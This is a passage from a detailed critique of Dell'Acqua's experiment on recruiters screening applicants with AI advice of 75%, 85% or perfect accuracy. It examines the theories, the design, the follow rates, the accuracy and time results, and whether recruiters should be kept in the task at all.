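| 0.25 | 1.01 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 90.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 105.8 | 95.7 | 90.4% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 111.1 | 105.6 | 95.0% |

In the "No AI" row, the worker does the work herself during the review time. The last column falls and then rises, like joint accuracy in Dell'Acqua's model. Here the worker can make mistakes, and the dip is rational because she gives up a little accuracy for more output. A firm paid by the project would gain from this, but a firm with a fixed pile of applications would gain only if it had another use for the time saved.

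A better AI lowers total output only if the worker overrates it enough. Suppose she believes the error rate is the square of the true rate. With an AI that is wrong half the time, she thinks it is wrong 25% of the time, reviews each project for about a minute and completes 81.7 successful projects. With an AI that is wrong 32% of the time, she thinks it is wrong 10% of the time, stops reviewing and completes 76.0, fewer than with the worse AI or with no AI.

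Underrating the AI is safer than overrating it. Output still rises as the AI improves, though it stays below what a worker with accurate beliefs would achieve. Moderate underrating can even raise the firm's profit, because it leads the worker to review more and take on fewer projects than she would with accurate beliefs. The firm wants some shift in that direction because it pays for the AI on every project, a cost the worker ignores.

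Qi and Wang give several reasons why experience may not correct these beliefs. AI models change within months, and their performance varies from task to task. People often find out whether the AI was right only if they follow its advice. In hiring, this means a recruiter who rejects an applicant the AI recommended will probably never learn whether the AI was right.

Unlike the earlier models, this account implies that better information should eliminate the reversal. An employer whose workers overrate the AI can publish its error rate or train them on its mistakes. These steps would have no effect in Dell'Acqua's model, where the recruiter already knows the AI's accuracy.

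The workers in Huang and colleagues' model are also fully informed, and their reliance on the AI can change abruptly. A tiny difference in how well a worker checks can decide whether she does the task by hand, checks the AI's result or accepts it unchecked. If recruiters behaved this way, some would still read carefully while others had stopped, and the average reading time would describe neither group well.

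### Counting the same evidence twice

A better AI can also lower joint accuracy when people don't reduce their effort. Suppose a recruiter carefully reviews an applicant and gives +3 for a well-known former employer, −2 for a weak skills test and −2 for a patchy work history. The total is −1, so she leans towards rejection. The AI then recommends an interview because of the same employer. She counts the employer twice by treating the recommendation as a fresh +3, so her total becomes +2 and she interviews the applicant.

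Economists call it *correlation neglect* when people treat pieces of evidence as independent even though they share a source. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) start from how much an AI can add to what a person already knows, then study how correlation neglect affects people who get AI recommendations. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, largely the same team (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out when correlation neglect makes a more capable AI harmful.

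In their model, a person answers a yes-or-no question using a set of clues, some of which she has and some of which the AI has. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. *Trust* is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. If she ignores the overlap completely, a more capable AI can make her less accurate when overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2. When trust is 1, this can happen only if she already has more than half of the AI's clues.

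A person who is right 76.0% of the time alone should ignore an AI whose clues are all among hers, since it adds no information. If she adds its evidence to her own at face value, her accuracy falls to 75.2% with an AI that is right 59% of the time and to 74.8% with one that is right 66% of the time. The better AI shares more of her clues, so she counts more of them twice. As the AI's accuracy rises further, hers recovers, returning to 76.0% when the AI has all of her clues, because counting every clue twice doesn't change which answer they favor.

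The effect is small, and it occurs only with poor AIs. Under the formula of Kong and colleagues, improving the AI lowers this person's joint accuracy with it only while the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. Lower trust can raise that limit to just over 69% at most. So even someone who ignores the overlap completely would do better with an AI that is right 85% of the time than with one that is right 75% of the time, unless the better AI also overlapped much more with what she knew.

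Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. People gave its evidence about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, a more capable AI could do harm only if overlap exceeded 86%. Overlap in the data was fairly low, which also made it hard to estimate whether people were neglecting the overlap.

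Trusting the AI too little reduced accuracy more than double counting did. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people working with it, and the researchers estimate that giving its advice the right weight would have added about 2.6 points. Too little trust could explain why, on Collins's reading of Dell'Acqua's results, people working with the 85% accurate AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

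### Different predictions about time, beliefs and pay

Most of these theories allow a better AI to lead to worse decisions, so a fall in joint accuracy wouldn't show which one is right. They differ more in what else should happen:

| Theory | Time per case with a better AI | Effect of telling people the AI's true accuracy | Effect of paying more for right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | Falls, with the remaining reading concentrated on doubtful scores | None, because they already know it | More reading |
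| Athey and colleagues | Falls on all cases alike, and further if the AI has the final say | None, because they already know it | More effort, if the pay raises the person's own stake in finding the answer |
| Bastani and Cachon; Yin and colleagues | Falls unless the bonus rises | None, because they already know it | More checking, but at a cost that climbs steeply as r falls |
| Qi and Wang | Falls, and falls too far if people overrate the AI | Restores checking by people who overrated it | More review if the pay depends on accuracy; no change if it only raises the reward per successful project |
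| Kong and colleagues | No prediction, because effort plays no part | Little, because people need to know about the overlap | No prediction, because effort plays no part |

Correlation neglect differs from the other theories in its prediction about time. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, which double counting doesn't explain. They could still have read less and then counted the AI's evidence twice.

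The idea that recruiters overrate the AI is harder to reconcile with the experiment, because their instructions stated how accurate their AI was, though they may have forgotten or disbelieved the figure. A direct test would be to ask recruiters to estimate the AI's accuracy after using it, and see whether those who guessed too high were the ones who had stopped reading.

Another test is to pay recruiters a bonus for right decisions. If they skip applications because reading isn't worth the effort, a large enough bonus should get them to read again. The bonus would have to be larger with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, by about two-thirds in Yin and colleagues' simple case.

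## How the recruiter experiment was run

Dell'Acqua paid his recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He offered every group the same terms, so the experiment can't show whether a larger bonus would get people to read more. He varied the AI that recruiters worked with and the description of it that they read beforehand.

### The recruiters and their pay

He hired 181 recruiters on an online platform for freelancers. (The number appears as 44 in one sentence of the paper, apparently by mistake, since each recruiter judged 44 applications.) All had at least a year of experience in recruitment and had done similar jobs on the platform, where together they had worked more than 50,000 hours. About 89% worked from the United States. The rest were in other OECD member countries, which are mostly rich, and had worked for American clients before. About three-quarters were women, and about three-quarters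 had a university degree.

The job advertisement came from "an independent consultancy" that was screening applicants for a large organisation, and it didn't mention research. A recruitment agency helped Dell'Acqua with the design and the wording, partly to make the job believable. Presenting the task as a real job is a strength of the experiment, because people who know a researcher is watching may read more carefully than they would at work.

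Each recruiter got one hour's pay at their usual rate. Rates ranged from $5 to $100 and averaged $40.25. The bonus depended only on accuracy, so a recruiter with the perfect AI could earn it more easily than one with no AI.

Dell'Acqua used *stratified* random assignment, which sorts people into similar sets and then randomly assigns the people within each set to groups. This makes it unlikely that one group ends up with, for example, most of the expensive recruiters. He sorted recruiters by gender, race, hourly rate, whether they were in the United States, how long they had worked on the platform, how many hours they had billed there and whether clients had left them feedback. He hired in batches and adjusted the random assignment as he went to keep the groups balanced.

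The lottery put 46 recruiters in the group with the 75% AI and 45 in each of the other three. The groups were similar but not identical. For example, 65% of recruiters in the 75% AI group said they had considerable recruiting experience, compared with 73% in the 85% AI group, a difference of about three people.

### The task

Recruiters saw one applicant at a time, on a web page with the applicant's name and buttons that each revealed a section of the application, such as education. Recruiters in three of the four groups also saw the AI's advice. The instructions describe this advice as a recommendation about whether to interview, but the final questionnaire refers to an "AI-recommended score". If recruiters did see a score, they could have used it to tell which cases were doubtful, as in Dell'Acqua's model.

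The recruiter then decided whether to interview the applicant, judging only the applicant's likely mathematical ability. Recruiters were told that the company would deal separately with its other hiring goals, such as other skills or location. They could choose as many applicants as they liked, and the right decision was to interview everyone whose mathematical ability was above a certain threshold. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the share of applicants above it. Without that share, the experiment is harder to compare with the model, in which the share of suitable applicants affects whether a better AI can lower joint accuracy.

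With each decision, the recruiter also chose one of five levels of confidence, from "not confident at all" to "extremely confident".

An hour for 44 applications allows about 82 seconds for each. Unaided recruiters took about twenty, so they were not short of time.

### Where the right answers came from

Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done, so a researcher couldn't use a firm's records to score many of its recruiters' decisions. Even for the people the firm hired, the record may be only a manager's opinion.

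Dell'Acqua avoided both problems by building the applications from the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). This survey tests the mathematical, language and problem-solving skills of a representative sample of working-age people in 24 countries. It also records personal details such as education, which he presented as parts of a job application. The "applicants" were real people who had taken a mathematics test but had not applied for this job. Because they all had test results, he could score decisions to reject as easily as decisions to interview.

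The test results are estimates. According to *What You Need to Consider Before*, a guide to using the survey's data, each person answered only a small subset of the questions. The data therefore include ten plausible numeracy scores for each person, based on their own answers and on how people from similar backgrounds did on the other questions. Someone near the threshold could be above it on some scores and below it on others. Dell'Acqua doesn't explain how he turned the ten scores into one right answer. Some decisions he marked wrong may have been reasonable, though this wouldn't obviously favour either of the two imperfect AIs.

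### The three AIs

The perfect AI made no predictions. It simply passed on the ability recorded in the survey data.

The other two came from an earlier experiment with about 400 software engineers, which Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran for *Biased Programmers?* (2020) to find out why algorithms make biased predictions. Each engineer wrote a program to predict mathematics scores from biographical details, using the same survey data, and applied it to 20,000 people whose scores the engineer had not seen. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, and 60 were freelancers. According to the study's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019), the students' homework grades and the freelancers' prizes and bonuses depended on how accurate their predictions were.

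The measure of quality was *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The 85% AI was based on the program with the lowest error. For the 75% AI, Dell'Acqua combined two programs from the middle of the ranking, and he reports that the result performed like a program at the 35th percentile of accuracy. If he averaged the two programs' predictions, he presumably counted percentiles from the best program down, because an average of two predictions can't have a larger mean squared error than the two have on average. On that reading, "Bad AI" was more accurate than most of the engineers' programs.

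The two screeners were separate pieces of software, and neither was a degraded AI, so they may have differed in which applicants they got wrong as well as in how many.

Before starting, recruiters read a description of their AI. The descriptions followed a common pattern, with these differences:

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it had performed before | "well" | "very well" | "extremely well" |
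| How the company felt about the candidates it selected | "pleased" | "very pleased" | "very pleased" |
| Mistakes on close calls | "some mistakes" | "a few mistakes" | Not mentioned |
| Recommendations that were correct | "the large majority", about 75% | "the vast majority", about 85% | "almost always", more than 99% |

The adjectives changed along with the percentages, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Recruiters who had either of the imperfect AIs also learned that its mistakes were on close calls, which gave them a hint about where checking would be most useful.

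### Practice and scored applications

Every recruiter judged the first four applications without AI and learned from a message after each decision whether it was right. Dell'Acqua uses these results as a rough measure of each recruiter's initial skill, which he adjusts for in some of his calculations.

From the fifth application to the twelfth, recruiters with an AI saw its advice, made a decision and again learned whether they were right. They could use this feedback to test the AI and work out when to trust it. Recruiters with no AI carried on as before. The supposed consultancy told recruiters it knew the right answers because the company had already evaluated these first twelve applicants.

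Eight applications are too few to tell the two imperfect AIs apart. On average, the 75% AI would make two mistakes in eight and the 85% AI would make 1.2. If the mistakes fell at random, more than a third of recruiters with the 75% AI would see at most one mistake. Recruiters' beliefs about their AI's accuracy at this point must therefore have come largely from the description.

The last 32 applications were the main part of the experiment. Recruiters got no more feedback, and only these decisions counted towards the bonus.

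We can roughly estimate C, the cost of reading in Dell'Acqua's model, from the bonus. The model sets the value of a right decision at 1. He doesn't give the bonus formula, but if the $20 was spread evenly over 32 decisions, each right decision earned about 63 cents. Twenty seconds of reading is worth about 22 cents at the average hourly rate, which would make C about 0.36. That is well above roughly 0.2, where the simplest version of the model stops predicting worse decisions with the 85% AI. But C could easily be lower. Freelancers depend on satisfied clients, so a right decision was probably worth more to them than its share of the bonus, and even someone who doesn't read an application spends a few seconds on it.

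### How decisions became scores

For each application, Dell'Acqua recorded whether the recruiter's decision matched the AI's advice. The follow rate is the share of decisions that matched. He also measured effort by the number of seconds the recruiter spent on the application and the number of clicks. Both measures are indirect, because a page can stay open while the recruiter does something else, and a recruiter can click on every section without taking much in.

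Accuracy has two measures. Binary accuracy is 1 if the recruiter interviewed someone above the threshold or rejected someone below it, and 0 otherwise.

The confidence-weighted score is based on a scale from 1 to 10 that combines the recruiter's decision and confidence rating. Decisions to interview range from 10 ("extremely confident") and 9 ("very confident") down to 6 (no confidence), and rejections range from 5 (no confidence) down to 1 ("extremely confident"). The ideal answer is 10 for an applicant above the threshold and 1 for an applicant below it. The score measures how close the recruiter's answer is to the ideal, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

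Suppose a recruiter is "very confident" that she should interview an applicant, which puts her at 9. If the applicant is above the threshold, she is one step from the ideal and scores 9. If the applicant is below it, she is eight steps away and scores 2. The full set of scores is the same for interviews and rejections:

| Confidence | Score if the decision is right | Score if the decision is wrong |
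|---|---|---|
| Extremely confident | 10 | 1 |
| Very confident | 9 | 2 |
| Confident | 8 | 3 |
| Not particularly confident | 7 | 4 |
| Not confident at all | 6 | 5 |

Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise their average on the confidence-weighted score by claiming more confidence. For example, if two recruiters are each right on 75% of applications, one who always answers "extremely confident" averages 7.75 and one who always answers "confident" averages 6.75, although their decisions are equally good. A difference between groups on this score can therefore come from better decisions, from confidence that better matches the decisions, or from more confidence alone.

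After the last application, recruiters answered 22 questions about themselves and the task, including how much they trusted the AI and how experienced they were. 72% said they had considerable experience in recruiting, and 30% said they had used AI advice in recruiting before. Dell'Acqua later uses these answers to compare more and less experienced recruiters. Because he asked at the end, a recruiter's answers may partly reflect how the task went.

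### Exclusions and the registered plan

The 181 recruiters made 7,964 decisions. Dell'Acqua leaves out each recruiter's first twelve decisions and all decisions from the 19 recruiters who failed a simple attention check. That leaves 162 recruiters with 32 decisions each, or 5,184 in total. The central comparison, between the groups with the 75% AI and the 85% AI, uses 2,592 of these decisions, made by 81 recruiters.

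Excluding the 19 recruiters who failed the attention check is a little awkward in a study of whether people stop paying attention. If a better AI made recruiters more likely to fail the check, the exclusion would hide part of the effect. But he reports that the 19 were evenly spread across the groups, and that the results are consistent when he includes them.

The main calculations compare each AI group with the group that had no AI. They adjust for the recruiter's characteristics, the application's place in the sequence and the application itself, since some applicants are harder to judge than others. The standard errors allow for similarity among decisions by the same recruiter.

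Dell'Acqua also *pre-registered* the experiment, meaning he filed a dated plan before collecting data. Without such a plan, a researcher can try many outcomes and calculations and report only those that give the desired result. Dell'Acqua writes that he registered his hypotheses, main analyses and variables before contacting any recruiter, and that the plan included both measures of accuracy.

He filed the plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF), an online service for researchers, at osf.io/qp8et, and kept it private. Nobody can edit or delete the plan. It was still under embargo when Collins wrote about the experiment in December 2024, so Collins couldn't check it. The OSF's *Account and Security FAQ's* limit embargoes to four years, after which the registration becomes public. The third chapter of Dell'Acqua's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), appears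 to report this experiment, and Columbia University published the thesis on 3 August 2022. If so, he must have registered the plan before that date, and the embargo should have ended by August 2026 at the latest. The plan would then be public unless it was withdrawn, which according to the OSF's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's* leaves only basic information about the registration.

The plan could show which measure of accuracy Dell'Acqua intended as the main one. Collins writes that the registration highlighted the confidence-weighted score, while the paper gives both measures equal weight. If the plan did name the confidence-weighted score as the main test, Dell'Acqua chose it before he knew it gave the stronger result.

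## What the recruiters did with the advice

Recruiters with the 85% AI took about ten minutes to get through the 32 scored applications, slightly less than the eleven minutes for recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75% AI took about sixteen minutes. The extra time made little difference to their interview decisions. On average they got 24.1 of the 32 right, compared with 23.8 for recruiters with the 85% AI and 23.1 for recruiters with no AI.

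The figures below are the no-AI averages plus Dell'Acqua's adjusted estimates of each AI's effect. A dagger marks a difference from the no-AI group that is significant at the 0.05 level.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Binary accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% † | 74.4% | 84.8% † |
| Confidence-weighted score | 7.08 | 7.37 † | 7.16 | 7.84 † |
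| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 † | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI did not differ significantly from unaided recruiters in accuracy, time or clicks.

### Following and overriding

The better the AI, the more often recruiters followed its advice. Dell'Acqua treats this mainly as a check that the experiment worked, since it suggests that recruiters noticed how good their AI was.

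Even so, recruiters with the perfect AI went against its advice surprisingly often, on about five of the 32 scored applications, and were wrong every time. They did this despite having been told how accurate it was and having seen it make no mistakes in the practice round.

Recruiters with the better AI, which was 85% accurate, overrode its recommendations on about eight out of 32 applications. This contradicts Mollick's claim in *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract adapted from his book, that they followed the recommendations blindly.

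Recruiters agreed with the 75% AI on 53% of applications, which is strangely low. A recruiter who ignored its advice and made mistakes at the unaided rate, unrelated to the AI's mistakes, would still agree with it on about 61%. For the 85% AI, the same calculation gives 66%, and recruiters agreed with it on 74%.

We can work out how many right and wrong recommendations recruiters overrode from the AI's solo accuracy, the follow rate and the joint accuracy. Per 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI must have overridden about 18 of its 85 right recommendations and 8 of its 15 wrong ones. Those with the 75% AI must have overridden about 23 of its 75 right recommendations and 24 of its 25 wrong ones. It is hard to believe that people who misjudge 28% of applicants on their own would catch nearly every mistake the 75% AI made, especially as those mistakes were supposed to be on close calls.

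One of the three figures may therefore not mean what it seems to. The AI may have been less accurate on the scored applications than the stated 75%, but even if it was right only 65% of the time, recruiters would still have caught about four in five of its mistakes. Dell'Acqua may also have counted agreement in a way his definition doesn't describe. The measure works for the perfect AI, where following the advice is the same as being right and both figures are 85%.

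The paper does not include the individual decisions needed to settle this. The 21-point gap in how often recruiters followed the two imperfect AIs is therefore less certain than its standard error of under two points suggests.

### Accuracy

Access to any of the three AIs raised recruiters' binary accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and their confidence-weighted score by an average of 0.38. About two-thirds or more of each gain came from the perfect AI, so these averages are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary screening software.

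The gains in binary accuracy were 12.5 points with the perfect AI, 3.1 with the 75% AI and 2.1 with the 85% AI. The last two gains have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so the 75% AI's gain is barely statistically significant and the 85% AI's is not.

The effects of the 75% AI and the 85% AI are almost the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. These results therefore don't show that the 75% AI helped recruiters and the 85% AI didn't. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes this kind of comparison as a common mistake in applied research.

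The relevant test compares the two AIs directly. The estimated gap is one point in favour of the 75% AI, with a p-value of 0.52. Judging from that p-value, the true gap could plausibly range from about four points in favour of the 75% AI to about two points in favour of the 85% AI.

Compared with no AI, the perfect AI raised recruiters' confidence-weighted score by 0.76, the 75% AI by 0.29 and the 85% AI by 0.08. The gap between the two imperfect AIs is about 0.21 (p = 0.06), on a scale where moving from "confident" to "very confident" in a right decision adds a full point. When Dell’Acqua also adjusts for recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four applications, the gap barely changes and the p-value becomes 0.05. He calls the difference significant in both versions, although the first p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

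He also points out that the 75% AI came out ahead in all four comparisons, two for each measure of accuracy. All four use the same decisions by the same 81 recruiters, so they are weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be.

Mollick adds that recruiters with the better AI "missed out on some brilliant applicants". Dell'Acqua's results combine two errors, rejecting suitable applicants and choosing to interview unsuitable ones, so they can't show whether recruiters missed such applicants more often with the 85% AI.

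### Time and clicks

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer on each application than unaided recruiters, an increase of about 50%. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less than unaided recruiters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for experience and initial accuracy, the difference was 8.8 seconds for the 75% AI and still about 1.5 seconds for the 85% AI.

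Recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as those with no AI, so the time gap between the two imperfect AIs comes almost entirely from recruiters with the weaker AI slowing down. The HBS AI Institute describes recruiters with better AI as moving faster and delegating more, but they were faster than recruiters with the 75% AI, not those with no AI.

"Falling asleep at the wheel" suggests that a good AI makes people do less than they would without it, and Dell'Acqua's model generally predicts this too. Recruiters spent less time with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, which fits that prediction. But they spent more time with the 75% AI than with no AI, which contradicts it.

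The model has an exception for cases where unaided recruiters reject nearly everyone unread. It doesn't seem to apply here, because the unaided recruiters clicked about eight times on each application.

Recruiters with the perfect AI fit the model least well. They clicked as often as unaided recruiters and took almost as long, even though reading could only lead them away from the right answer. Perhaps they felt they owed the client an hour's work, or wanted to see why the AI had recommended someone.

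Recruiters with the 85% AI took as long as unaided recruiters, but they may have spent less of that time on the application itself, because reading and considering the AI's advice takes a few seconds. Their clicks show no sign of this, however, since they opened the application's sections about as often.

The click data also give little support to the claim that the 75% AI made people work harder. Recruiters with this AI made 0.7 more clicks per application than unaided recruiters, or 0.2 more after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy. Neither difference is significant, nor is the difference in clicks between recruiters with the 75% AI and those with the 85% AI (p = 0.29, or 0.49 after the adjustment). Recruiters with the 75% AI didn't use their extra ten seconds to open many more sections. They may have read the same sections more carefully or spent longer deciding whether to believe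 the AI.

A few recruiters may also account for much of the extra time. The standard error for the 75% AI group's time is 2.8 seconds, against 1.7 for each of the other AI groups, which suggests that times varied more within that group. Dell’Acqua reports averages but not medians, so a recruiter who left several pages open while answering the phone could noticeably raise the group's average. But such accidents would have to be concentrated in one group to produce a difference this large.

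Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not appear again if someone repeated the experiment, but is more optimistic about time and effort. The evidence is stronger for time than for accuracy, but weaker for clicks.

### From the first half to the second

According to the abstract of Dell'Acqua's paper, recruiters with the 75% accurate AI "learned to interact better with their assigned AI and improved their performance". The HBS AI Institute also says these recruiters learned the AI's weaknesses and compensated for them. Mollick adds that recruiters with the more accurate AI did not improve over time.

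The paper's comparison over time gives little support to any of this. Dell'Acqua splits the 32 scored applications into two halves. Recruiters with the 75% AI raised their binary accuracy from about 74.2% in the first half to 76.9% in the second. Unaided recruiters improved just as much, from 70.9% to 73.8%, and recruiters with the 85% AI improved slightly more, from 72.8% to 76.3%.

The lead that recruiters with the 75% AI had over unaided recruiters barely changed between the two halves, going from 3.3 points to 3.1, and from 0.295 to 0.302 on the confidence-weighted score. It should have grown if they had learned something from the AI that they would not have learned working alone. In the body of the paper, Dell'Acqua calls the differences between the halves minimal.

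The general improvement may not come from learning either. Recruiters got no feedback on these applications, and the later applicants may have been easier to judge.

The time recruiters spent on each application gives slightly more support to the idea that they learned. Recruiters with the 75% AI went from about 33 seconds per application in the first half to 28 in the second, while unaided recruiters stayed at 20. Because the recruiters with the AI kept their lead in accuracy, Dell'Acqua suggests that they may have grown tired but also become more efficient. It's also possible that the extra seconds weren't improving decisions much in the first place. He doesn't test whether the drop is larger than chance would produce, and it may not be, since the estimate for each half has a standard error of three to four seconds.

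Recruiters could also have learned during the practice phase, for which Dell'Acqua gives no results. In a final questionnaire, he asked recruiters whether they had learned to use the AI's recommendations more successfully over time, but he doesn't report their answers.

### Recruiters with more experience

Dell'Acqua writes that the effects of AI quality came mainly from more experienced recruiters. He splits the sample first by recruiting experience and then by previous use of AI advice.

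The 113 recruiters with considerable recruiting experience gained 3.1 points in binary accuracy from the 75% AI and 1.0 from the 85% AI. The 49 with less experience gained more from the 85% AI (2.5 points) than from the 75% AI (0.4). The 47 recruiters who had previously used AI advice also gained more from the 75% AI (4.6 points) than from the 85% AI (0.6), while the other 115 gained about two points from either.

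His explanation is that experienced recruiters think more independently. That would help them with an AI that often needs correcting and hurt them with one that doesn't. The results for the perfect AI fit this explanation, since the AI raised accuracy by 10.9 points among recruiters with considerable experience and by 16.8 points among the rest.

These groups are small, however. The 49 less experienced recruiters were spread over four conditions, about a dozen in each. Dell'Acqua gives a separate estimate for each subgroup but does not test whether the estimates differ.

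*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, warns against concluding that a treatment worked differently in two subgroups because the result was significant in one and not in the other. Showing a difference requires a *test of interaction*, which checks whether the gap between the two effects is larger than chance would produce. The guide cites a survey of 50 trial reports in which 35 included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used such a test.

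The published figures allow a rough version of the test. The gain from the 75% AI was 2.7 points larger for recruiters with considerable experience than for the rest, with a standard error of about 3.1 points on the difference. It was also 2.7 points larger for recruiters who had used AI advice before than for those who hadn't, with a standard error of about 2.8. Chance could easily produce either difference. With the perfect AI, the gain differed by about six points for each kind of experience, but even these differences are not statistically significant.

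With the 75% accurate AI, recruiters who had used AI advice before spent 16 seconds longer per application than comparable recruiters without AI, and recruiters new to AI advice spent seven seconds longer. The nine-second difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 6.6 seconds, so it may be due to chance.

Dell'Acqua reports consistent accuracy results when he defines experience in other ways. The results are therefore less likely to depend on where he drew the line between more and less experienced recruiters, but these checks don't add any recruiters to the comparison.

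Experienced recruiters gained less from the 85% AI than less experienced ones, but they still did slightly better with it. Unaided, they were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the less experienced. Adding the gains from the 85% AI gives about 74% for experienced recruiters and 72% for the others. Dell'Acqua confuses gains with results in writing that experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruiting, repeats this claim as an established finding.

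With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters had lower binary accuracy than other recruiters, at about 84% against 87%. Their confidence-weighted score was still slightly higher, at about 7.9 against 7.8.

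## What the results can and cannot show

Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI would have made better decisions by accepting every recommendation. They were right about 74% of the time, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time. Recruiters using the 75% accurate AI were right about 75% of the time, so their good and bad overrides cancelled out. Collins compares the recruiters with the AI alone in his critique of the experiment. Dell'Acqua's paper doesn't, although it asks how an employer should combine people and software.

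Collins concludes that the recruiters with the 85% AI should have relied on it more. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of looking for ways to keep them attentive. The results for the perfect AI support his view. Recruiters who had it were right 84.8% of the time, which is no better than the 85% AI would have done alone. At the average hourly rate, an employer would pay about $21 for a recruiter to go through 100 applications with the 85% AI, and would get about eleven fewer right decisions than the AI would make alone.

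Other experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was larger when the AI was the better one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar result for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies.

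### Whether to remove the recruiter

Dell'Acqua argues for keeping a recruiter because recruiters know things the software doesn't and because applicants game the software, for example with websites that let them test a CV against screening algorithms before they send it. Some of what a recruiter knows may also be hard to put into a form that software can use.

His experiment left out both reasons. The "applicants" had answered a skills survey and weren't applying for a job, so they had no incentive to tailor their answers to an algorithm. The recruiters saw biographical details from the same survey that the programmers had used to build the AIs, so they probably had little information that the software lacked. Collins's conclusion therefore fits this task well, but it doesn't settle what to do when a recruiter has spoken to the applicant.

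However, the two reasons would have to be strong to justify keeping a recruiter. If applicants' gaming lowered the software's accuracy from 85% to 80%, an employer would still do better without a recruiter who performed like these. For accuracy alone to justify her pay, gaming would have to lower the software's accuracy by more than ten percentage points without also fooling her.

An employer could also have the AI decide some applications and the recruiter decide others. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, studies that divided a task between a person and an AI had better results, measured against the better of the two working alone. They treat this as something to test in future experiments, because those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

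The 85% AI gave right advice ten points more often than the 75% AI, but recruiters' right decisions plausibly rose by no more than about two points. In the version of the model where recruiters can misjudge an application they have read, the same improvement in the AI raised right decisions by eight points. If both AIs were as accurate on the scored applications as Dell'Acqua states, the recruiters wasted most of the improvement. That conclusion is much safer than the claim that the better AI made their decisions worse.

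### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

We can roughly estimate from Dell'Acqua's averages how many right and wrong recommendations recruiters overrode. The table shows these estimates as rates. Its first column gives the rates for a recruiter who ignores the advice and makes mistakes as often as recruiters without AI, independently of the AI's mistakes.

| | Ignores the advice | 75% AI | 85% AI |
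|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 28% | 5% | 48% |
| Share of right advice rejected | 28% | 31% | 22% |

The results for the 85% AI look like ordinary, imperfect reliance. Recruiters moved towards the AI's answer both when it was right and when it was wrong. Per 100 applications, this gained them about five right decisions and lost them about three, which accounts for their two-point lead over unaided recruiters.

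Most of the recruiters' remaining mistakes came from overriding the AI. They got roughly 26 applications in 100 wrong, rejecting right advice on 18 and accepting wrong advice on seven. "Falling asleep at the wheel" describes only those seven. The recruiters were about 2.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but with an AI this accurate, that ratio would have to exceed 5.7 for overriding to reduce mistakes overall.

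Recruiters with the 75% AI chose correctly 95% of the time when its advice was wrong, but only 69% of the time when its advice was right. The second figure is slightly lower than the overall rate for unaided recruiters. Taken literally, these results mean that the AI helped recruiters only when its advice was wrong.

One possible explanation for the 53% follow rate is that this AI's mistakes were easy to see. Suppose unaided recruiters would have correctly judged 95% of the applicants the AI misjudged, but only 65% of the others. A recruiter who ignored the advice would then agree with it on about 50% of applications, instead of the 61% expected if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated. The 53% follow rate would be slightly above this 50%, and correct advice would have helped a little.

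But obvious mistakes would not be the close calls that the instructions described. The recruiters and the AI also relied on the same kind of information, so both are likely to misjudge an applicant who is good at mathematics but whose education and work history suggest otherwise. Shared information normally makes two judges err together more often than by chance. With the 85% AI, the recruiter and the AI were both wrong on about seven applications in 100, against four expected by chance. With the 75% AI, they were both wrong on between one and two in 100, against an expected six.

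The other explanation is that the published figures are inconsistent, most likely because the follow rate for the 75% AI is wrong. The evidence that a weaker AI made recruiters better at catching mistakes depends on that rate. If recruiters had followed the 75% AI on 74% of applications, as they did the 85% AI, and their joint accuracy were unchanged, they would have accepted 47% of its wrong advice, almost the same as the 48% for the 85% AI.

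### One algorithm at each level of accuracy

Even if every figure is correct, the experiment can't separate the effect of how many mistakes an AI makes from the effect of which mistakes it makes, because all the recruiters in the 85% group had one AI and all those in the 75% group had another.

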